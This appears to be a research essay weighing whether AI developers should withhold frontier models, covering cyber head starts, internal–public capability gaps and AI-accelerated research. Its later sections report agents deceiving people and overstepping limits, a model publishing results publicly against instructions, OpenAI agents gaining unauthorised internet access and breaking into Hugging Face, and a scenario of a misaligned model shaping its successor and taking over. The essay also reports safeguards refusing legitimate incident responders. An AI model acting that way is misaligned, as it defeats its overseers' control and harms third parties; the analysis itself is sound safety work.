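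VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Checking false alarms leaves volunteers less time to fix real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

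VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because maintainers used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers found them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that nobody fixed in time.

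The longer a flaw stays unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November. Some of these may be bugs that Anthropic's own models found twice. When outsiders found a flaw independently, they found it before the maintainers had dealt with Anthropic's report, and an attacker could have done the same without telling anyone.

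A published fix protects only the people who install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. The article adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Other models find bugs too, so Mythos does not account for all of that patching.

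### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A rival was already close on at least one benchmark, ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the benchmark's creators reported in May that Mythos Preview had solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model reached 15.

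Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, solved 24.9% with a two-hour limit. The tests may have been set up differently, and OpenAI's customers got Sol with safeguards, but AISI's universal jailbreaks seemed to leave Sol's hacking ability intact. A skilled attacker could therefore have had something comparable to Mythos Preview about three months after Glasswing began, which is roughly how long the software industry normally allows for dealing with a single flaw. Delaying the release of Mythos's hacking ability any further would have done little to keep such ability from skilled attackers.

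Less skilled attackers can get AI help without the withheld model. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency blamed widely available hacking frameworks, programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex.

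Holding back a developer's best model does nothing about an open model that attackers have already downloaded. Resellers, however, pass on access to commercial models, so they cannot supply a model that its developer has not released or has given only to vetted partners. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

It did say that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, which are mistakes in how an organisation runs its systems. A partner scanning source code with Mythos would not necessarily find them. The rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence that Glasswing failed at its task. It also doesn't show how many attacks there would have been if criminals had also had Mythos Preview since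 the spring.

Each stronger model restarts the contest between attackers and defenders. On 1 December the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest of AISI's ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The testers had not planted any flaws in that range for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Maintainers who need two weeks to fix a serious bug are much slower than that.

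### Defenders refused by safeguards

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models under test. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened.

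Willison sees this as evidence that restrictions meant to make people safer may be doing the opposite. The incident makes a strong case against over-strict safeguards, since usage policies constrained Hugging Face's investigators but not the attacker. It is weaker evidence against holding periods, because the models that refused were already on sale. But a withheld model would have been just as useless to Hugging Face, and a public release helps defenders only if the safeguards let them do their work.

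The incident also shows that attackers can download a model, GLM-5.2, that is good enough to make sense of a complicated intrusion. That does not make it as good as Mythos Preview at writing new attacks, but much of the everyday work of hacking is easier than writing new attacks.

### Misuse over months and years

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, AI forecaster Eli Lifland considers the effects of delay over several time scales. Lifland argues that holding back the first model that poses a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably lowers that risk over weeks and months. Lifland doesn't think Mythos poses that much risk, and tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

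The effect of holding a model back is less clear over roughly one to five years. Public releases show people what each model can do and give more defenders the means to protect themselves. If a developer skips several releases, the public loses these benefits.

Lifland thinks delay is likely to make misuse worse in the longer run. One reason is the risk of a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the public model normally improves a little every two months, and banks and hospitals adjust their defences each time. If the developer holds back four versions and then releases the fifth, banks and hospitals face ten months of improvement in one day. Another reason is that the worst weapons may come from technologies that future, far more capable AI systems will invent. Lifland argues that how well society adapts to AI in general would then matter more than any particular defence against hacking or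 disease.

Lifland also considers a permanent version of the head start, in which a developer never releases a frontier model to the public and always gives defenders a much better model than the public has. This might be the best policy against catastrophic misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and require great discipline, and a single rival or open-weight developer that refused to join could end the advantage for everyone.

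These are one forecaster's judgements, and nobody has measured the longer-term effects. The short-term claim has some independent support. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The size of any jump depends on how the developer ends the hold. Anthropic gave the public most of Fable 5's abilities in June but restricted its hacking skills, then offered those skills to more vetted users in October. Staged access makes a jump smaller, unless a thief or a rival releases everything at once.

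### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The head-start argument was made for software, and it works much less well for biological weapons. Finding a software flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit, so security teams need a model that understands attacks, and refusals hinder them a great deal. Once a team has written a fix, it can send it to millions of machines at almost no cost, so a few months of early access can make software permanently safer.

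Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching software. A vaccine takes research, trials and manufacturing, and then people have to agree to take it. Three months of early access would leave most of the population as vulnerable as before. Lifland therefore thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in computing.

Lifland adds that refusals are a better remedy in biology than in cybersecurity because they do less harm to defenders. Most doctors and public health workers don't need instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The filters still block some harmless questions, but Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 suggests that a developer can reduce this problem. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make identical requests, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

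The two dangers therefore justify different kinds of delay. For hacking, a developer can give trusted defenders early access and base the length of the delay on how fast they fix flaws and how soon attackers will catch up. For biological weapons, it makes sense to hold the model until its refusals work reliably and to keep those refusals after release. A longer delay would help only if somebody used the time to build defences, such as tighter checks on synthetic DNA orders. An equally capable open-weight model without refusals would remove the protection in both cases, but software maintainers would keep the fixes they had already made.

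### Who should get early access

Anthropic chose its second group of Glasswing partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covers more than 15 countries and includes companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

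It makes sense to give access first to organisations whose software is widely used, because one repair protects everyone who installs the update. But this leaves out most of the people who have to defend themselves. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the best cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand of those. The developer can't admit everyone who asks, because each new partner adds another place where a thief could get at the model or an employee could carelessly expose it.

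In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to verified applicants. Defense Access covers responding to incidents, analysing malicious software and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations authorised to test safety systems. The Hacker News reports that in a hacking evaluation with 50 tasks, Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 at the Defense level. At the Red Team level they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without any safeguards. Anthropic therefore needs to be much surer of the people it admits to Red Team Access than of those it admits to Defense Access.

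The Hugging Face case suggests approving incident responders for access in advance, since a company under attack has no time to apply. Open-source maintainers need early access too, but they also need people to check reports and write fixes. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was over twenty times the number of known fixes from the open-source scans by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

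## How large does the gap between internal and public models become?

A developer's own staff may already be using a new model while customers and security teams wait for it. The staff's lead depends on how long the wait lasts and how fast AI improves in the meantime.

### From months to ability

Suppose some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and the public model is *L* months behind the internal one. The lag then contains L/d doublings, which gives

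internal ability ÷ public ability = 2^(L/d)

Take a lag of three months. If ability doubles every six months, the lag covers half a doubling, and the internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If ability doubles every three months, the internal model is twice as capable. With a doubling every month and a half, it is four times as capable. Other lags work the same way:

| Ability doubles every | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag |
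|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The formula works only for quantities that double at regular intervals, such as METR's time horizon. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, but for more recent models it doubles about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. With a three-month lag, the internal model's time horizon would be about 1.3 times as long as the public model's at the earlier rate and about 1.8 times as long at the newer one.

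Many other measures don't keep doubling. Epoch AI reports that its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. A three-month lag on that index is 3.5 points. The ratio of two scores is meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Success rates can double only until they approach 100%. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls as models improve.

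An ability can keep doubling while the index rises steadily. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compared Anthropic's version of the index with METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the score. Each extra point multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor, so a gap in points can be converted into a ratio of time horizons.

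### Five points on Anthropic's index

The most detailed public data on the gap come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their report charts the scores of Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots on the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Anthropic calculates this index by Epoch's method but adds its own internal benchmarks, so the scores are not interchangeable with Epoch's.

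Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the gap in ability between internal and public models for each day from late February 2026, when an early Mythos Preview became available to staff, to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had suspended Fable 5.

AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before the recent acceleration, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. At that rate, five points is a little under four months of progress. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or about 29 points a year. At this faster rate, five points is about two months of progress.

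The gap is easier to picture in terms of task length. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months while AECI rose by 15.5 points a year, each doubling took about 4.5 points. A model with a five-point lead could then handle tasks slightly more than twice as long. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* predicted time horizons of 15.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview, a ratio of 2.2. On average, then, Anthropic's staff were ahead of its customers by about as much as Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7.

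METR's direct tests suggest a gap of similar size. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the time horizon, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, as about 12 hours for public models and more than 16 for internal ones. METR has very few tasks longer than 16 hours, so the true internal figure could be much higher. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about an hour and a half for public models and three to four hours for internal ones, a ratio of 2 to 2.7. Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5 at the time.

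Brinton's average hides large swings, since the gap jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one. The scores are also imprecise. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and all the older scores shifted slightly.

The dates used to measure the gap are also uncertain. METR's chart places each internal snapshot on the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. A small team may have had the model earlier, which would make the true gap larger. But a model can also improve between its first internal use and its launch. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas the index predicted 4.6 hours for the version Anthropic announced in April. AISI also found a substantial difference between early and launch versions on some hacking tests. Counting the wait for Mythos-level ability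 from late February therefore includes time before staff had all of that ability.

Index scores don't measure how heavily a company uses its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that the companies have something like 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users. Even if everyone had the same model, a developer that can run thousands of copies on one problem would get much more out of it. Releasing the model closes the gap that Brinton measured, but not the gap in computing power.

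### Is the gap growing?

The gap in index points is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lag before public release, so it grows if models improve faster or the public waits longer.

The evidence for faster progress is fairly strong, though the size of the change is uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so METR may have better grounds for its conclusion than it could publish, but outsiders can't check them.

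Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace did not change apart from one jump at Mythos. Some of the increase in the estimate may come from how the models are dated, though. If the chart dates older models by their public release and the newest ones by their first wide internal use, the newest scores appear earlier than they would on a consistent timeline, which makes the line look steeper.

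OpenAI's data show a similar trend. In November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Nobody can reliably estimate how much useful work a drop in loss yields, and much of a model's practical skill comes from later training, so this does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times faster. But the data come from another company and another stage of development, so a quirk in AECI can't explain them.

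Progress on some abilities may not have sped up at all. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration beginning with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found no sign of one on one of its four measures. That measure uses WeirdML, a set of coding problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on this kind of task. If so, the same delay in release leaves public models much further behind internal ones on the tasks developers train for than on other tasks.

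The length of the wait is harder to predict. Patel expects it to grow because preparing a release takes people and computing power away from research. As research speeds up, diverting those resources sacrifices more progress, while the reward for releasing shrinks, since a leading developer could expect to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. Patel also thinks companies may fear a backlash. Once models can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish, which Patel expects within a year or two, each release could provoke workers and governments in a way that private research does not.

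Developers' need for revenue is a reason to doubt this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for the chips that research needs, so a company that stopped selling good models would have to find that money elsewhere. A weaker version of Patel's argument still holds. To keep its customers, a developer has to sell a model at least as good as its rivals' public models, but that model may be much less capable than its own best. If the leading companies all held back, none of them would lose many customers.

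The dates so far do not show waits for public release getting steadily longer. The wait was six months for GPT-4, fifteen weeks from the first internal use of Mythos to the release of Fable 5, and at least five weeks for GPT-5.6, counting from the start of private testing. Recent waits have often lasted weeks, though Anthropic's pause in November could make the next one longer.

But a shorter wait can leave a larger gap when models improve faster. Epoch AI puts progress among non-reasoning models, the kind available when OpenAI built GPT-4, at 6 points a year. At that pace, a six-month wait leaves a gap of 3 points. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, a 15-week wait leaves a gap of more than 8. The wait fell by about 40%, but the progress made during it nearly tripled. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different indexes. If the pace doubled again, Anthropic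 would have to cut its average lag from about two months to one to keep the gap at five points.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If a new model lets a developer's researchers work twice as fast, three months of work yields six months of progress at the old speed. That would be nearly 8 points on AECI instead of 4. The effect can also compound. If an even better internal model arrived halfway through and let them work at three times the old speed, the same three months would yield seven and a half months of progress.

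The developer would get the speed-up from automated AI research even if it released the model, but holding the model back denies the same help to everyone else. Automated research also makes a lag of a given length matter more. The acceleration may run out, because it continues only if each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR's *Notes* describe a paper that models when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself.

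METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

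Company staff report large gains. Anthropic published an estimate that Mythos Preview raised productivity about fourfold, and a METR study found about a twofold increase, but METR (2026) notes that both reports come with strong cautions. Anthropic also reported that staff were merging eight times as many lines of code. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. A whole company can speed up by less than its individual researchers do if they are all waiting for the same chips.

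OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A simple calculation shows what such a figure could mean for research speed. If agents take over a share *p* of the work at no cost in human time, people are left with 1 − *p*, and

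speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

Research goes 1.3 times as fast with p at 23% and 1.85 times as fast with p at 46%. The second figure is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, though the match is partly luck. The formula could overstate the speedup because OpenAI's staff presumably choose tasks they think an agent might manage, people have to check the results, and much research consists of longer projects or waiting for experiments to finish. It could also understate the speedup because it ignores useful work that agents do and nobody would otherwise have had time for.

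In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same OpenAI data. Naam asks how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 80%. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

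Both accounts can be right, because agents can finish nearly half of the jobs that take an afternoon and still fail at more than a fifth of those that take fifteen minutes. Critics of Naam have objected that some of those short tasks may have been impossible for anyone. How much the failures matter depends on how easily staff notice them. A crashed training script wastes a few minutes, but a subtly wrong analysis can mislead a team for weeks. Naam's comparison does weaken the idea that internal models can handle tasks twice as long. That ratio comes from tidy benchmark tasks, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such benchmarks would predict.

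The evidence on research judgement is also mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so by the lag formula a researcher whose model is three months old has half the benefit. Eight tasks are a small sample, but if the trend holds, research judgement is among the skills in which the public falls behind fastest.

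Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

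Models therefore seem good at running and choosing experiments but still poor at inventing new methods. This is compatible with a twofold speed-up, because much of AI research is programming, monitoring and trial and error. But if people must still do a quarter of the work, the formula allows at most a fourfold speed-up, however good agents become at the rest. That limit would rise as models learned to invent methods, and outsiders may be slow to notice the change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

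### What rivals gain from a release

Releasing a model narrows the internal–public gap, but it also gives the developer's competitors a better model to use for their own research or for distillation. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Competitors' use of the model brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leading developer's advantage.

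Suppose the leading developer's new model doubles its research speed, while the older model available to a rival raises the rival's speed by half. If the leader holds the new model back for three months, it makes progress that would have taken six months at the old speed, and the rival makes four and a half months' worth, so the lead grows by a month and a half. If the leader releases the model on the first day instead, both make six months' worth of progress and the lead stays the same. Release makes the rival a third faster without slowing the leader, so the field as a whole moves faster.

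How much this matters depends on which rival gets the model. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 within weeks of Fable 5's launch, so it probably had little to gain from using Anthropic's model. Companies further behind would gain more, but access would not give them the chips to run thousands of copies or large experiments.

Lifland tentatively thinks the benefits of public release outweigh the help it gives rivals. Patel and Brinton go further and argue that smaller gaps would make the race between companies less intense. Brinton says a long lag between internal use and release intensifies the race unnecessarily. But a company may also race harder when it is close enough to win, and a rival's release brings it closer. None of the three offers evidence on which effect is stronger, and the answer could differ between American companies, which can often guess what their rivals have, and foreign ones.

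A developer can limit how much its public model helps rivals by training it to refuse frontier AI research requests or by filtering them. Lifland thinks this could weaken the effect, and Patel thinks it might be sensible. Anthropic tried it with Fable 5. But the gap between internal and public models then remains for AI research, even if the developer and its customers use the same underlying model. Lifland considers faster safety research one of the main benefits of public release, and that work often requires training and modifying models. A filter that cannot distinguish independent safety researchers from competitors' engineers would reduce that benefit.

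## What can go wrong while only the developer uses the model?

A developer that withholds a new model from the public still uses it internally. Staff have it write code and run experiments, and they give it access to company computers, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. This creates several risks, but a risk counts against withholding only if releasing the model would have reduced it.

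### More access and fewer safeguards

An internal system can have different safeguards, permissions, users and tasks from a public one, according to Stix and colleagues. The most sensitive of these tasks is AI research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in April the company's staff relied on Claude Mythos Preview for research, training other models and security, in some settings with little human involvement. The model could use the company's computing resources but could not manage access controls.

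Anthropic examined six ways a misaligned model in that position could do lasting damage. The model could quietly put too little effort into safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt the data that trains its successors. It could also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. A chatbot helping a customer with an essay has no opportunity to do these things, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of them, so the company could not rely on restricted permissions alone to rule any of them out.

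In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its broad estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July was the unreleased Model 2, which the company describes in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily. Since Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, a safety check tied to public release would not apply to it.

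Many people outside a company's staff can also have access to models with weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

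Faster public release would not have helped, because Anthropic was selling models throughout those eleven months. It already had the filters but had not applied them to this traffic. Withholding a model does little to change the risk of misuse by staff and contractors, since they can keep using less restricted versions after the public gets a filtered one.

### How a flawed model could shape its successor

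Lifland's main argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* concerns a model that can do AI research on its own. It has four steps:

1. The developer uses the model to build a more capable successor while the public still has an older model.
2. The model has aims that its developer did not intend, and nobody has noticed.
3. Because the model does the research, its aims determine those of the successor.
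4. The developer tests the successor before releasing it, but by then the successor may be capable enough to take over and may be able to pass the test by appearing safe.

Lifland thinks a check just before the successor's public release would probably come too late, even though the catastrophe would happen after release, because the developer would already have made the decisive mistake of letting a misaligned model do the research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after the last good chance to intervene.

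Lifland gives several reasons why people would struggle to keep such a successor from the public. It might outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Companies or countries racing each other would be under strong pressure to use it. Even if the developer refused to release it, the model might escape, or someone might steal the weights and release them.

The third step is the most doubtful. A model that writes training code and generates training data can influence its successor, and Anthropic lists corrupted training data among the dangers. But people still choose much of what goes into training, and they may notice a problem or train it away without knowing its source. The successor is likely to inherit the model's aims reliably only if the model does nearly all the research and people can no longer follow its work. Models that are still poor at inventing new training methods have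 not reached that point, though the recent pace of automated AI research is a reason to settle the question early.

Even if every step holds, the successor's misalignment comes from the internal research, not from withholding the model. The research would do the same damage if customers got the model on the day the research began. Withholding does remove a chance for outsiders to notice the problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A developer that withholds a model does its research without that evidence.

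Weeks of uneventful public use are strong evidence against careless misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against patient deception. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle decide that it cannot risk discovery and do nothing noticeable for many months, even after public release, though the company considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6.

For models that can fully or nearly automate AI research, Lifland thinks developers should ideally release them publicly before using them for internal research. A developer could release sooner or, as with a waiting period, start the research later. Starting later leaves time to test safeguards but slows the company's own progress. Lifland also concedes that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use or development. Anthropic's delays in autumn 2026 fit that idea,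 but they do not show that one delay led to the others.

### Is a model safer inside the company?

A misaligned model would probably have to be more capable to take control from inside a company than after a wide release, as Lifland accepts. Suppose that, on some scale, a model needs a capability score of 80 to take control once it is publicly available and 100 while it is confined to the company. A misaligned model that scores 90 could then take control only if it were released, so withholding it would prevent a catastrophe.

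The hold may protect the public for only one generation of models. If staff use the withheld model for AI research and it helps build a misaligned successor that scores 110, the successor can take control from inside the developer. Withholding is therefore a much better defence if the developer also keeps the model away from AI research.

One reader of Lifland's essay guessed that models used internally pose a much greater risk of takeover than public ones, which is compatible with the higher threshold. A developer's strongest models are available inside the company first, and those models may have access to training runs and security systems that no customer could give them.

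Internal use also lets the developer find misalignment before customers encounter it. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check, described in the model's system card. During the check, only a small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and changed its training in response.

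A short check is bound to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest actions in fewer than one in 500,000 responses, so testers would need more than about 350,000 responses to have a 50% chance of seeing a single case. Anthropic also found it hard to imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents happened. Limiting access to a few people made the check safer, but those people could observe the model in fewer kinds of situations.

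OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work on its own for long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

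Both cases support a period of limited, monitored use before public release, but they don't show that this use has to include building the next model. Lifland would prefer developers to try models in lower-stakes settings first. For example, a company could have staff use a new model for office work and customer support for a month while keeping it away from training code and security systems. The company would still see how the model handles long jobs, and mistakes would do less damage.

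### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It also examined whether such a group could withstand attempts to stop it. METR had unusually detailed access for an outside evaluator. The four companies let it use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning, and they shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

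METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity. In June, it reported that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

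The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and found weaknesses, but METR judged that these would be very hard for current models to exploit.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This is more reassuring for a company that already suspects a problem than for one that has not noticed it, because the investigation and the shutdown both depend on somebody raising the alarm. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

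Withholding a model does not create this risk, because companies run agents on their own systems whether or not customers can buy the same model. What an agent can do there depends on the company's security. METR therefore thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for judging misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. Periodic assessments would include models such as Model 2 and would not give companies a reason to delay or rush a launch.

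The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, so a company that disliked its results could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

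The companies, however, had no right to approve the final report. That gave METR more independence than it had in its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that were based on private information. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 5 December it had no second report on its home page, though it listed Amazon among the companies that had taken part in pilot risk assessments.

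### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to training runs in May. The table combines dates from that account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
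| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents makes an internal OpenAI service fail |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
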